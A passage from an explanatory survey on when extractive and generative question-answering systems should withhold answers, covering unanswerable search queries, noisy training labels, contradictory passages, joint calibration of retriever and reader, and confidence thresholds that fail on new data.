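| SpanBERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 85.8 | 58.9 | 8.3% | 20.1% | 75.8 |

Training on unanswerable questions lowered all three readers' F1 scores. The result looks better for web search, where Su and colleagues do not count a mistaken null answer as an error. By that measure, the added sentence turned far fewer right answers into wrong ones. The readers had also become better at choosing between spans, as the last column shows. With the null answer disabled, they held up better against the added sentences than readers trained only on answerable questions, and on average this advantage extended to five other datasets.

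Tran and colleagues added a sentence to the paragraph that repeated most of the question but inserted "not" before an adjective. The paragraph still contained the right answer elsewhere, yet the F1 of readers trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell by 57 to 61 points. The readers switched from a right answer to a null one on 38% to 45% of all questions, and from a right answer to a wrong one on another 18% to 23%. The researchers suspect that such readers find the sentence most like the question and judge from that sentence alone whether the passage has an answer.

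### Why real search questions go unanswered

Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to mislead, whereas most people who search want an answer. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi examined 450 queries from Natural Questions that every annotator had agreed the Wikipedia page didn't answer. The last column of the table shows how often ETC, one of the strongest readers at the time, misjudged whether queries of each type had an answer.

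| Why the query had no answer | Share | Example | ETC's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-defined query | 38% | "the judds love can build a bridge album" | 7.2% |
| Factual query, wrong page | 25% | "when is this is us season 2 released on dvd" | 24.1% |
| Needs a longer explanation | 20% | How two breeds of mountain dog differ | 22.9% |
| Annotators missed the answer | 8% | "who played will smith's girlfriend in independence day" | 48.6% |
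| Needs several passages | 6% | How many Indian states have an international border | 18.5% |
| False premise | 3% | "what harry potter movie came out in 2008" | 14.3% |

The error rate for false premises comes from only 14 queries, and where annotators had missed an answer, some of the reader's "errors" were correct. The clearest contrast is that ETC usually recognised ill-defined queries but misjudged about a quarter of the factual queries paired with the wrong page. The factual queries were harder when the page looked relevant because it shared words with the query. The Billy Joel answer, which the reader gave with high confidence, is one of these errors.

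Asai and Choi also compared how well strong readers could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones in the two datasets.

| Source of the judgement | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common label | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| A model that saw only the question | 63.0% | 72.7% |
| A strong reader with the text | 94.1% | 82.5% |

Access to the text raised accuracy by 31 points on SQuAD 2.0 but by only 10 on Natural Questions. The comparison isn't exact, because the reading models were different and the one for Natural Questions had to search a whole page instead of a single paragraph. But it suggests that much of the apparent skill at rejecting search queries came from recognising badly formed ones. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) also cites an analysis that found SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions generally easy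 to detect.

Difficulty recognising when a page has no answer also limited overall accuracy. ETC's F1 on short answers was 57.4, about the same as one human annotator's 57.5. It rose to 62.5 when the researchers told the system what type of answer the query had, if any, and to 68.3 when they also gave it the right paragraph.

Better retrieval could fix only some of these cases. For the factual queries, Asai and Choi found about three-quarters of the missing answers on websites other than Wikipedia and most of the rest on other Wikipedia pages. But 41% of the sampled queries were ill-defined or had a false premise, and no passage can properly answer those. These proportions depend on how researchers define the categories and where the questions come from. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) sorted 100 unanswerable queries from the same dataset and classed 20% as not being questions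 and 4% as vague. In TyDi QA, whose questions come from native speakers of 11 languages, factual questions paired with the wrong page made up 50% to 74% of the unanswerable samples in the five languages studied.

### Passages that contain the answer by accident

Many training sets pair a question and its answer with retrieved passages but don't mark which passages support the answer. Developers therefore use a program that labels every passage containing the answer's text as a supporting passage. This method, called distant supervision, avoids labeling by hand but produces false positives.

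For the question "Which country's capital is Dublin?", for example, the program would accept a paragraph that describes Dublin as the largest city in Ireland. The paragraph contains the word "Ireland" but does not show that Dublin is the capital. Training still raises the probability of "Ireland", so the reader learns to give an answer without evidence. Even in a paragraph that supports the answer, a later mention of the answer may have nothing to do with the question.

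The Dublin example comes from Lin, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Denoising Distantly Supervised Open-Domain Question Answering*, who added a paragraph selector to reduce the effect of such passages. The selector is a small neural network that compares each retrieved paragraph with the question and applies a softmax across paragraphs. The system weights the reader's probability for an answer *a* in each paragraph *p<sub>i</sub>* by the selector's probability for that paragraph, then adds up the results:

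$$P(a \mid q, P) = \sum_{p_i \in P} P(a \mid q, p_i)\,P(p_i \mid q, P)$$

Here *q* is the question and *P* is the set of retrieved paragraphs. An answer scores higher if several paragraphs that the selector rates as likely support it. A paragraph that the selector rates as irrelevant has little influence, even if the reader model gives a high probability to an answer from it.

The selector raised exact match from 38.5% to 42.2% on Quasar-T, from 55.6% to 58.8% on SearchQA and from 42.6% to 48.7% on TriviaQA, compared with giving every paragraph equal weight. The gain was largest on TriviaQA, where typically only one or two of the retrieved paragraphs contained the answer. The gain was less than one percentage point on two much smaller datasets.

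The faulty labels still affected the selector, because part of its training pushed it to favour every paragraph containing the answer's text. Lin and colleagues therefore compared it with a selector trained separately on those labels alone. The two were about equally good at finding paragraphs with the answer's text, but training the selector together with the reader produced more correct answers (58.8% against 57.0% on SearchQA and 41.1% against 40.6% on Quasar-T). Joint training may have helped the system separate real evidence from accidental mentions, though the difference is small. Like DPR's passage scores, the selector cannot reject every paragraph.

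Xu and colleagues found that removing every training passage without the answer's text worked much worse than keeping a random sample of what the retriever returned. They trained the same reader on different selections of passages and tested it on those that their ranking model placed highest.

| Training passages | F1, Quasar-T | F1, SearchQA | F1, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with the answer's text | 41.6 | 47.9 | 66.4 |
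| Random sample | 56.5 | 68.0 | 70.4 |
| Random sample, then a sample weighted towards relevant passages | 57.5 | 68.8 | 71.0 |

Most of the improvement came from training on passages that don't contain the answer. Favouring relevant passages later in training added at most a point. These results fit Clark and Gardner's explanation of why readers learn shortcuts.

### Contradictory and outdated passages

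When a system reads many passages, disagreement between them could serve as a warning. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) tested whether such disagreement lowers confidence in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, mainly using FiD, which composes an answer from up to 100 passages. FiD could answer from memory but rarely did. On Natural Questions, it copied 96.6% of its answers from the passages. When none of the passages contained the right answer, it still copied 82.9% of its answers, so nearly all of those were wrong.

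Chen and colleagues took questions that FiD had answered correctly and replaced the answer in every passage with a random name, date or number of the same type. FiD then gave the replacement 64.5% of the time and the original answer only 2.4% of the time. A version trained and tested with a single passage gave the original answer 10.1% of the time. They attribute this difference to weaker retrieval, because a model whose training passages often lack the answer learns to rely more on memory.

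They then made the passages disagree. The right answer appeared on average in 16.7 of the 100 passages for each question, and they replaced it in a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of those. These contradictions only marginally affected the model's confidence. When answers conflicted, the model tended to choose the one that matched its memory, and a few of the most relevant passages influenced it far more than the rest. A separate calibrator, trained to make the system abstain on examples with conflicting answers, helped moderately.

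FiD also missed changes in meaning. For the question about the Bills, the researchers changed "won" to "did not win" or "might win", so the passage no longer supported 1995. Such models often still returned the original answer with high confidence, as extractive readers had in earlier work.

Passages often disagree with what a model learned in training because they are outdated, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists updated information among the main causes of such conflicts. A system that reads only one passage, as Su and colleagues describe for web search, can't find the conflict by comparing it with another. The null answer doesn't help either, because an outdated passage does answer the question. To detect the error, the system needs information from outside the passage, such as its date or a newer source.

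### Confidence in the passage and in the answer

Off-topic passages should be easier to handle, because the retriever also scores how well each passage matches the query. *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale* (Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues, 2022) studies how to use that score. The paper attributes much of a reader's overconfidence to training on passages that contain the answer, which leaves the reader confident on passages that don't. Its extractive system, DPR, also trains on passages without the answer, but they affect only the score for choosing between passages. DPR learns its span scores from passages that contain the answer.

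A reader's probability assumes that the passage is a good one, so the confidence of the whole system should also include the chance that the retriever has found the right text:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{D} P(D \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, D)$$

*D* is a set of retrieved passages, ten in the main experiments. The first factor is the retriever's confidence and the second is the reader's. Either can be too high, so the researchers compared ways to correct them.

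The simplest correction was temperature scaling. With a temperature *τ*, the probability of an option with score *z<sub>k</sub>* becomes

$$P_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{z_m/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With the scores of 6, 5 and 3 from the earlier example, a temperature of 2 lowers the top span's probability from 0.705 to 0.547. Developers usually choose the temperature that maximises the probability of the right answers to held-out questions.

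Dhuliawala and colleagues tried three versions of calibration. The first corrected only the reader and treated the retriever as perfect. The second fitted the retriever's temperature to retrieval labels, then the reader's temperature to answers. The third fitted both temperatures jointly to the correct final answer.

Joint fitting is harder because the retriever keeps ten passages and drops the rest. Standard training makes small adjustments and measures their effect, but a hard cut-off hides that effect. The researchers added random noise to the retriever's scores, which amounts to drawing passages at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be drawn. They then replaced the cut-off with a series of softmaxes that give each passage a partial weight. After each softmax, they lowered the scores of passages that had already received weight, so that others could fill the remaining places.

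They also tested two more flexible methods. Temperature prediction uses a small network to choose new temperatures for each question. The forecaster uses a set of decision trees to predict from the raw scores whether the answer is right, much like Kamath and colleagues' calibrator. The table shows ECE on Natural Questions, in percentage points. The generative system was FiD.

| System and method | No correction | Reader only | Separately | Jointly |
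|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive, temperature scaling | 37.1 | 8.56 | 10.32 | 2.94 |
| Extractive, temperature prediction | 37.1 | 8.11 | 7.42 | 2.38 |
| Extractive, forecaster | 37.1 | 4.68 | 12.74 | 2.96 |
| Generative, temperature scaling | 55.1 | 47.31 | 33.47 | 3.75 |
| Generative, temperature prediction | 55.1 | 45.22 | 35.31 | 3.56 |
| Generative, forecaster | 55.1 | 5.40 | 11.35 | 4.21 |

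The error before correction came from overconfidence. Joint correction did best in every row, although the forecaster removed most of the error using the reader alone. Correcting the reader and retriever separately was often worse than ignoring the retriever, which the researchers attribute to string matching. The expected answer to "Who won the women's worldcup in 2017" was "England", so a passage about a world cup to be held in England counted as a success for the retriever. Fitting the retriever to such labels makes its confidence match how often passages contain the answer's text, which can be more often than they support the answer.

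Including the retriever mattered less in a third task, checking whether retrieved sentences support or refute a claim. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 7.02 to 1.42 with the reader alone and to 1.15 with the reader and retriever together. The retriever found suitable evidence 94% of the time, compared with 77% for question answering, so its score had less uncertainty to capture.

Ranking improved much less than calibration. The next table gives the AURC as a percentage (lower is better).

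| Method | Extractive | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 47.39 | 53.57 |
| Temperature scaling | 43.68 | 44.85 |
| Temperature prediction | 42.64 | 43.21 |
| Forecaster | 44.21 | 39.10 |
| Perfect ranking | 26.71 | 22.25 |

For the extractive system, the best method removed 94% of the calibration error but closed only 23% of the gap to a perfect ranking. For the generative system, the forecaster closed 46% of the gap. It lowered confidence by 46% on wrong answers and by 38% on right ones, so most of the reduction did little to separate the two.

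Temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence, but it doesn't reliably move right answers up the ranking. Suppose one question has a single rival span that scores 1.5 points below the best span, and another has ten rivals that each score 4.5 points below. The top spans have probabilities of 0.818 and 0.900, respectively. A temperature of 2 lowers these to 0.679 and 0.487, which reverses their order. Such reversals cannot happen when every question has only two candidates.

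Results on temperature scaling in language models are mixed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats the ranking as unaffected by temperature scaling. But Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that one well-chosen temperature improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes the method as ineffective when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token.

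Si and colleagues had also found that lowering the ECE did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. This was still true when they compared spans from all ten passages instead of only the top one. Temperature scaling then reduced the ECE from 27.1 points to 4.0, but their stricter measure only fell from 43.6 to 42.5. The temperature chosen on Natural Questions also transferred imperfectly to SQuAD, where it left an ECE of 12.4 points and the system answered just 12.4% of questions correctly.

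Dhuliawala and colleagues' corrections did better in a test of ranking. They calibrated FiD on Natural Questions, then mixed in TriviaQA questions. The uncorrected system's AURC got significantly worse as the share of unfamiliar questions grew, while the AURC of the corrected versions stayed steady. The simplest correction was the most stable when the extractive system read 50 passages instead of 10. Its ECE stayed near 3 points, while ECE rose to about 5 with temperature prediction and the forecaster.

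The query about "corrie" shows how the retriever's score helps. Corrie is a nickname for *Coronation Street*, a British soap opera with thousands of episodes, but the retriever returned a passage about *Clarkson*, and the reader answered "ten". The table compares the reader's confidence on this query with its confidence on the Harry Potter query, which has a false premise because no Harry Potter film came out in 2008. Each cell shows the reader's confidence multiplied by the retriever's, and some products are slightly off because the factors are rounded.

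| Correction | Corrie | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 × 0.49 = 0.49 | 0.99 × 0.79 = 0.78 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.99 × 0.23 = 0.22 | 0.98 × 0.54 = 0.53 |
| Temperature prediction | 0.90 × 0.18 = 0.16 | 0.85 × 0.43 = 0.36 |
| Forecaster | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The reader's confidence alone would have given almost no reason to doubt "ten". Multiplying it by the retriever's confidence of 0.49 halves the figure even before any correction. Joint temperature scaling then leaves the reader's confidence at 0.99 and lowers the retriever's to 0.23, so nearly all of the further drop in the combined figure comes from lower confidence in the passage.

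For the Harry Potter query, the retriever found a passage about *Half-Blood Prince*, a 2009 film. The passage has a high retrieval score because it is on topic, even though the year is wrong. With temperature scaling and a threshold of 0.4, the system would withhold "ten" but still show an answer about the 2009 film.

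## Withholding doubtful answers in web search

When an answer is doubtful, a search engine can leave it out and show only the links. Su and colleagues built a system for this in 2019. A second model estimates whether the reader's answer is right, and the system displays the answer only if the estimate passes a threshold. The reader stays unchanged, so a developer can add the system to most extractive readers.

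### Which mistakes count

A reader's output for a query falls into one of five groups, and Su and colleagues count only two of them as risk:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Null answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage contains the answer | No risk | **Risk** | No risk |
| Passage does not contain the answer | Not possible | **Risk** | No risk |

The paper's choice to count a null answer as harmless even when the passage contains the answer is debatable. According to the paper itself, direct answers save people the effort of clicking and reading, especially on phones, so withholding one must do some harm.

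In *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) measured that downside in a laboratory. Thirty people each looked for answers to 20 questions on prepared result pages. Some pages had only links, and others had an answer at the top, either useful or useless.

| | No answer | Useful answer | Useless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 103.9 s | 86.5 s | 88.6 s |
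| Results clicked | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Tasks finished without a click | 1.7% | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.31 | 4.51 | 4.43 |
| Self-rated success, out of 5 | 4.34 | 4.42 | 4.39 |

When a page left out a useful answer, people took about 17 seconds longer and made nearly one more click, but they did not rate their success significantly lower. This supports treating a missing answer as a minor error, though not a harmless one. Only six people saw the pages without answers, and a different group saw the pages with answers, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Participants were also told to find an answer, whereas someone on a phone might give up.

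The study does not show how much worse a wrong answer is, because none of its useless answers was chosen for being false. They were on topic but did not address the question. Wu and colleagues suggest that people sometimes trusted the answer box too much, since they stopped without clicking more often when the box held a useless answer than when there was no box.

If missing answers cost nothing, a system that never answers has a perfect record, so risk means little without coverage. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023), which concerns questions about images, uses a score that charges a fixed cost *c* for each wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a missing one earns nothing, showing an answer with probability *p* of being right is worthwhile when

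$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 0.9. This rule works only if the confidence is calibrated.

### How the method works

BERT computes its vectors in a stack of layers, each of which revises the output of the one below. Ordinarily, the reader uses only the last layer's vectors to choose the answer. Su and colleagues attached a probe to every layer, a simple linear model that predicts the answer from that layer's vectors alone. Each probe scores positions and applies softmax as the reader's last step does, but with its own start and end vectors. The probes are trained on the same loss as the reader, and their training leaves the reader unchanged. They show which positions look like the start and end of the answer at each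 layer.

A small network called PROBE-CNN turns these probabilities into a confidence score from 0 to 1. It stacks the lists from all the layers and applies two rounds of convolution, which looks for patterns across neighbouring entries. It then keeps only the strongest signals, sorted by size, and combines them into the score. The researchers sorted them this way because they expected uncertainty to depend on how the signals are distributed rather than on where they occur.

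The researchers expected unstable signals to indicate a doubtful answer. They plotted three examples from BERT. For the right answer, one position stood out from the bottom layer to the top. For the two wrong answers, several positions stood out, and the pattern changed from layer to layer.

PROBE-CNN needs examples of the reader's mistakes, so it trains on data that the reader has not trained on. Each step takes a right answer *i* and a wrong answer *j*, with confidences *g<sub>i</sub>* and *g<sub>j</sub>*, and reduces the loss

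$$\max(0,\; 1 - g_i + g_j)$$

A right answer with confidence 0.9 and a wrong one with confidence 0.3 give a total loss of 0.4. If the right answer has confidence 0.6 and the wrong one 0.8, the loss is 1.2. The calculation excludes null answers because the system has nothing to withhold.

This loss rewards separation and not calibration. Since both confidences lie between 0 and 1, the expression is never negative, and its average over all pairs is

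$$1 - (\text{average confidence of right answers}) + (\text{average confidence of wrong answers})$$

Suppose a pattern of signals appears in 20% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Giving that pattern a confidence of 1 minimises the loss, even though a third of the answers with it would be wrong if right and wrong answers were equally common. The paper describes the output as the likelihood that the answer is right, but the training does not push the output toward that likelihood.

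To set the threshold, a developer chooses an acceptable risk, say 10%, and finds the confidence above which 10% of the answers in a labelled sample are wrong.

### Results on Sogou queries

The Sogou data came from 30,000 logged queries that short answers could satisfy, with about ten passages each. Su and colleagues compared their method with MaxProb and two kinds of averaging. The first averages the start and end probabilities from versions of the reader saved after each pass through the training data. The second averages three readers trained from different random starting values, following *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016).

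Averaging the probabilities from several readers (an ensemble) lowers confidence when the readers disagree. Suppose each of three readers gives its top span a start and an end probability of 0.95, for a MaxProb of 0.90. If all three have the same top span, the combined MaxProb is still 0.90, even if that span is wrong. It falls to about 0.4 if only two agree, and to about 0.1 if all three differ.

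The table gives the AURC for BERT as a percentage, where lower is better.

| Source of confidence | Sogou | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 15.28 | 27.02 |
| Average over training passes | 14.95 | 26.40 |
| Ensemble of three readers | 14.58 | 23.99 |
| Probe on the last layer only | 14.60 | 24.39 |
| Probes on all layers | 14.16 | 23.41 |
| Perfect ranking | 5.23 | 7.92 |

The probes did best on both datasets, but on Sogou they closed only 11% of the gap between MaxProb and a perfect ranking. They beat the ensemble by about 3%. The paper highlights their larger advantage with BiDAF, an older reader, which was nearly 8%. The probes' practical advantage is that they take less computation, since they run one reader per query instead of the ensemble's three.

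More than half of the improvement over MaxProb came from the last layer alone, with a smaller gain from the earlier layers. A network trained on held-out mistakes could apparently learn a good deal from all of the final probabilities, whereas MaxProb uses only the highest one.

The figures for a perfect ranking also indicate how often the reader was wrong. If a share *e* of the answers is wrong, a perfect ranking has no risk until coverage reaches 1 − *e*, and its area is

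$$e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

An AURC of 5.23% implies that about 30% of the ranked answers on Sogou were wrong, and 7.92% implies about 37% on SQuAD 2.0. A random order would have an AURC equal to the error rate. On Sogou, MaxProb's AURC was 60% of the way from that of a random order to that of a perfect one, and the probes' AURC was 65% of the way. On SQuAD 2.0, the figures were 34% and 47%.

### Unanswerable questions

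Errors were hardest to detect when the passage did not contain an answer. With BiDAF on Sogou, MaxProb and both kinds of averaging often gave these errors confidence scores as high as those of correct answers. The probes separated these errors from correct answers better, but not well. Su and colleagues suggest that such errors may leave no clear or stable pattern in the model's layers.

BERT's results support the same conclusion. The next table uses another measure of ranking, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 50%.

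| Source of confidence | Sogou, all | Sogou, answerable | SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 74.2% | 85.5% | 64.3% | 78.2% |
| Ensemble | 74.9% | 87.5% | 68.6% | 83.9% |
| Probes | 75.5% | 88.0% | 69.6% | 85.5% |

All the methods ranked answers much better when every passage contained the answer, as in the second column and in SQuAD 1.0. On Sogou, the probes beat MaxProb by 2.5 points in this setting, compared with 1.3 points on all questions.

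The researchers were surprised that SQuAD 2.0 was harder than the real search data from Sogou. They found that the unanswerable questions crowdworkers wrote for SQuAD 2.0 closely matched their passages, while Sogou's often had no answer because the passage was barely related. The retriever's score might help with such passages, as it did in Dhuliawala and colleagues' joint calibration, but PROBE-CNN does not use it.

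### What the study did not test

The experiments do not separate rare queries from common ones, and the tables do not include calibration error, so the paper supports its opening claim about long-tail queries only with argument and other studies.

The training and test data also came from the same source, so the results do not show whether PROBE-CNN would work on a new kind of query. The paper does not explain how the query-passage pairs were divided, and with ten passages per query, the same query could appear in both training and test data. It also does not report whether a threshold set for a chosen level of risk kept the risk within that level on new queries, which is what someone running a search engine would most need to know.

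PROBE-CNN also had the advantage of learning from nearly 50,000 labelled Sogou pairs that the reader had not trained on, whereas MaxProb and the averages had no such training. A simpler model trained on the same pairs would have been a fairer baseline. Kamath and colleagues published a calibrator of this kind a year later.

### Other ways to predict a reader's mistakes

Chakravarti and Sil (2021), in *Towards Confident Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested a similar idea on a stronger reader, ALBERT. Their second model, Mr.C, is a set of decision trees. It uses the probabilities of the top spans, how much those spans overlap, the probability of a null answer and the rarity of the question's words.

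Mr.C also uses a signal from inside the reader. It treats the reader's answer as correct, computes the training loss, and measures how much that loss changes when each question word's vector is changed slightly. A large change in the loss tends to mark an important word that the passage does not match well.

When asked what government structure the Aztec and Inca had in common, the reader answered "absolute monarchy", with a score of 0.94, from a passage about the Inca alone. Mr.C lowered the score to 0.41. For a question about the minimum ratio of water to cement in workable concrete, the reader answered 0.35, although according to the passage such a mix might not blend thoroughly. Mr.C lowered the score for that answer from 0.81 to 0.19.

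The table shows the area under the ROC curve. Unlike Su and colleagues, Chakravarti and Sil count a mistaken null answer as an error and a correct one as a success, so the figures are not comparable with those above.

| Reader trained on | Tested on | Reader's own score | Mr.C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0 | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions, short answers | 55.4% | 65.9% |
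| Natural Questions | Natural Questions, short answers | 92.5% | 92.6% |

After the move from SQuAD 2.0 to real Google queries, the reader's own confidence score was little better than guessing, even though the researchers supplied the paragraphs that annotators had marked. Mr.C helped most on these queries but still ranked answers poorly. Chakravarti and Sil report that on answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions alone, Mr.C did slightly worse than the reader's own score, at 95.9% against 97.3%.

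Mr.C also provides limited evidence on whether rare wording predicts mistakes. The rarity of the question's words was not among its ten most useful signals on either dataset, but neither dataset was designed to cover rare queries, and a query can be rare without containing a rare word.

Other researchers had the second model read the text itself. In *No Answer is Better Than Wrong Answer* (2020), the second model starts as a copy of the reader and rescores only the part of the document that holds the chosen answer, which adds little computation. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, report that also giving the model information about the question and passage improves its predictions of whether answers are right by 5% to 10%.

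Predicting a reader's mistakes from the full text can also work less well than using MaxProb. Varshney, Mishra and Baral trained a BERT model to do this on held-out SQuAD questions. Its AURC, where lower is better, was 14.7 on SQuAD against 6.7 for MaxProb, and averaged 60.3 on five other datasets against 46.7. Their best method, averaging 30 randomised runs of the reader, reached 44.4 on the other datasets, a small gain for the extra computation.

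### The same threshold on new data

A threshold that works on familiar questions can fail on others with little warning. Varshney and Baral (2023), in *Post-Abstention*, trained a reader on SQuAD and applied the same MaxProb thresholds to ten other datasets. These are some of the results at a threshold of 0.68:

| Dataset | Coverage | Risk | Risk with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 47.9% | 15.4% | 34.2% |
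| Natural Questions | 41.7% | 45.3% | 66.1% |
| TriviaQA | 47.1% | 54.0% | 68.1% |
| HotpotQA | 49.3% | 58.3% | 68.3% |
| SearchQA | 34.5% | 82.6% | 87.1% |

The system answered about as often on HotpotQA as on SQuAD, but its answers were wrong nearly four times as often, which a developer tracking only coverage would not have noticed. The researchers deliberately used a very small version of BERT, with 11 million parameters, to leave room for improvement, so the error rates are higher than a full-sized model's would be.

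Labelled examples of the new questions help, though how much depends on the questions. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, trained second models on 500 examples from each new dataset. The reader was RoBERTa, trained on SQuAD. Their method hides words in the question and passage to estimate how much each affects the answer, then adds up the effects by type of word, such as proper nouns in the question. The table shows the reader's F1 on the quarter of questions with the highest confidence.

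| Source of confidence | SQuAD with misleading sentences | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 72.4 | 82.1 | 79.7 |
| Kamath and colleagues' features | 81.4 | 82.1 | 80.8 |
| With the effects of words added | 92.3 | 85.4 | 82.6 |

The misleading sentences came from Jia and Liang. On those questions MaxProb was almost useless, since F1 was 72.4 on the most confident quarter and 70.4 on the most confident three-quarters. Using the effects of words made a large difference, perhaps because the added sentences all mislead in a similar way, which 500 examples are enough to reveal. On the two ordinary datasets, the method gained only about 3 points over MaxProb. It also has to rerun the reader on many altered versions of each question, which would be slow in a search engine.

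A confidence threshold can fail by chance even when the questions stay the same. If exactly 10% of the answers above the threshold are wrong in a small sample, the true error rate may well be higher. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a safer rule, which uses the sample to calculate a plausible upper limit on the error rate and requires that limit to meet the target. This accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for a change in the queries. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* warns that thresholds chosen for a given risk do not carry over to unfamiliar data.

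A system can also re-examine its candidate answers before withholding a response. Varshney and Baral trained another model to do this with the reader's ten best spans whenever the reader withheld an answer. With a threshold of 0.68 on SQuAD, this raised coverage from 47.9% to 52.7% and risk from 15.4% to 16.4%. Lowering the threshold to reach the same coverage would have given a risk of 16.8%, about 0.4 percentage points higher than with the extra model.

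### Separate thresholds for two kinds of error

Su and colleagues' method uses one confidence score for both kinds of wrong answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether one score is enough for language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered from memory, so "unanswerable" here describes the question, not a passage. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but it was about the same for answers to unanswerable questions as for ordinary wrong answers.

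Simple classifiers that used the models' internal states detected unanswerable questions much better than classifiers that used confidence, with areas under the ROC curve of 97% to 99% compared with 54% to 67%. Much of that success came from the wording of the questions, since a classifier that used only their words scored 87%. On real Reddit questions, some of which rested on a false premise, the classifiers that used internal states scored 69% to 73%, and those that used confidence scored 50% to 58%.

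Wagner then set one threshold for whether a question was answerable and another for whether the answer was right. Each kind of error had its own limit, which the system had to meet after allowing for chance. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the two thresholds together kept 75% of the right answers, while a single confidence threshold kept 31%. The limit on ordinary wrong answers was loose, at 50%, because the models were often wrong. In a test on the Reddit questions with the largest model, the system answered 8 of the 77 false-premise questions in the sample, or 10%. Allowing for chance raised the upper bound to 18%, so the threshold failed to meet a target of 15%, although the rate on new questions was 6.6%.

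## Language models that read search results

Many systems now pass search results to a language model instead of an extractive reader. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model writes its answer, so it can combine several passages or state something that none of them contains. It can also answer from memory when the passages are poor. In some products the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Developers call such a model an agent.

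An extractive reader's confidence is the probability it assigns to one span relative to the others. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, but these probabilities don't directly measure its confidence in the answer, because it could word the same answer in many ways. Commercial systems also often hide them. Researchers therefore tend to ask the model how confident it is. The prompt for BrowseComp, a 2025 test of agents on questions that take persistent searching, tells the model to give an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. *LoHoSearch* (2026), a test of long searches, uses the same prompt.

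Models also express confidence in words such as "probably", which different readers take to mean different probabilities. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates how confident an answer would sound to readers and corrects that estimate using answers known to be right or wrong. A language model then rewrites the answer with a phrase that matches the corrected estimate.

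A language model can decline to answer in its own words instead of returning a fixed null answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) therefore grades responses as correct, abstaining or hallucinated, and separately judges whether the retrieved documents were enough to infer the answer. Together, the two labels show whether a model that answered wrongly guessed without enough evidence or misread the evidence it had.

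### Why search complicates the measurement

Search changes both accuracy and confidence, which makes overconfidence harder to track. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions right without search, with an average confidence of 0.85. With search, it gets 60% right, with an average confidence of 0.95. The gap between confidence and accuracy has shrunk from 65 points to 35, but the model may now be more confident in its wrong answers, which is worse for anyone who sees one. Researchers could therefore find that search increased overconfidence if they looked only at wrong answers, but they would find that it reduced overconfidence if they measured the overall gap.

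### Confidence in wrong answers

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers. They note that agents with tools consistently show larger calibration errors than models alone on BrowseComp and similar tests, and they asked whether all tools have this effect or only some. Their main comparison tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with about 3 billion parameters, in three settings. It answered from memory, with a search tool that the prompt told it how to use, and with the same tool after the researchers had also trained it to search through reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers.

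They then averaged the model's stated confidence in each setting over the questions it got wrong in all three, so that every average covered the same questions. They repeated the experiment with mathematics problems and a tool that runs Python code. Each cell below gives the average confidence on these wrong answers, with the model's accuracy on the whole dataset in brackets.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, no extra training | Tool, after training |
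|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

Xuan and colleagues found that search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and that training it to search made it more confident still. The code tool had the opposite effect. For both tools, they report a statistically significant change between the model without the tool and the model trained to use it.

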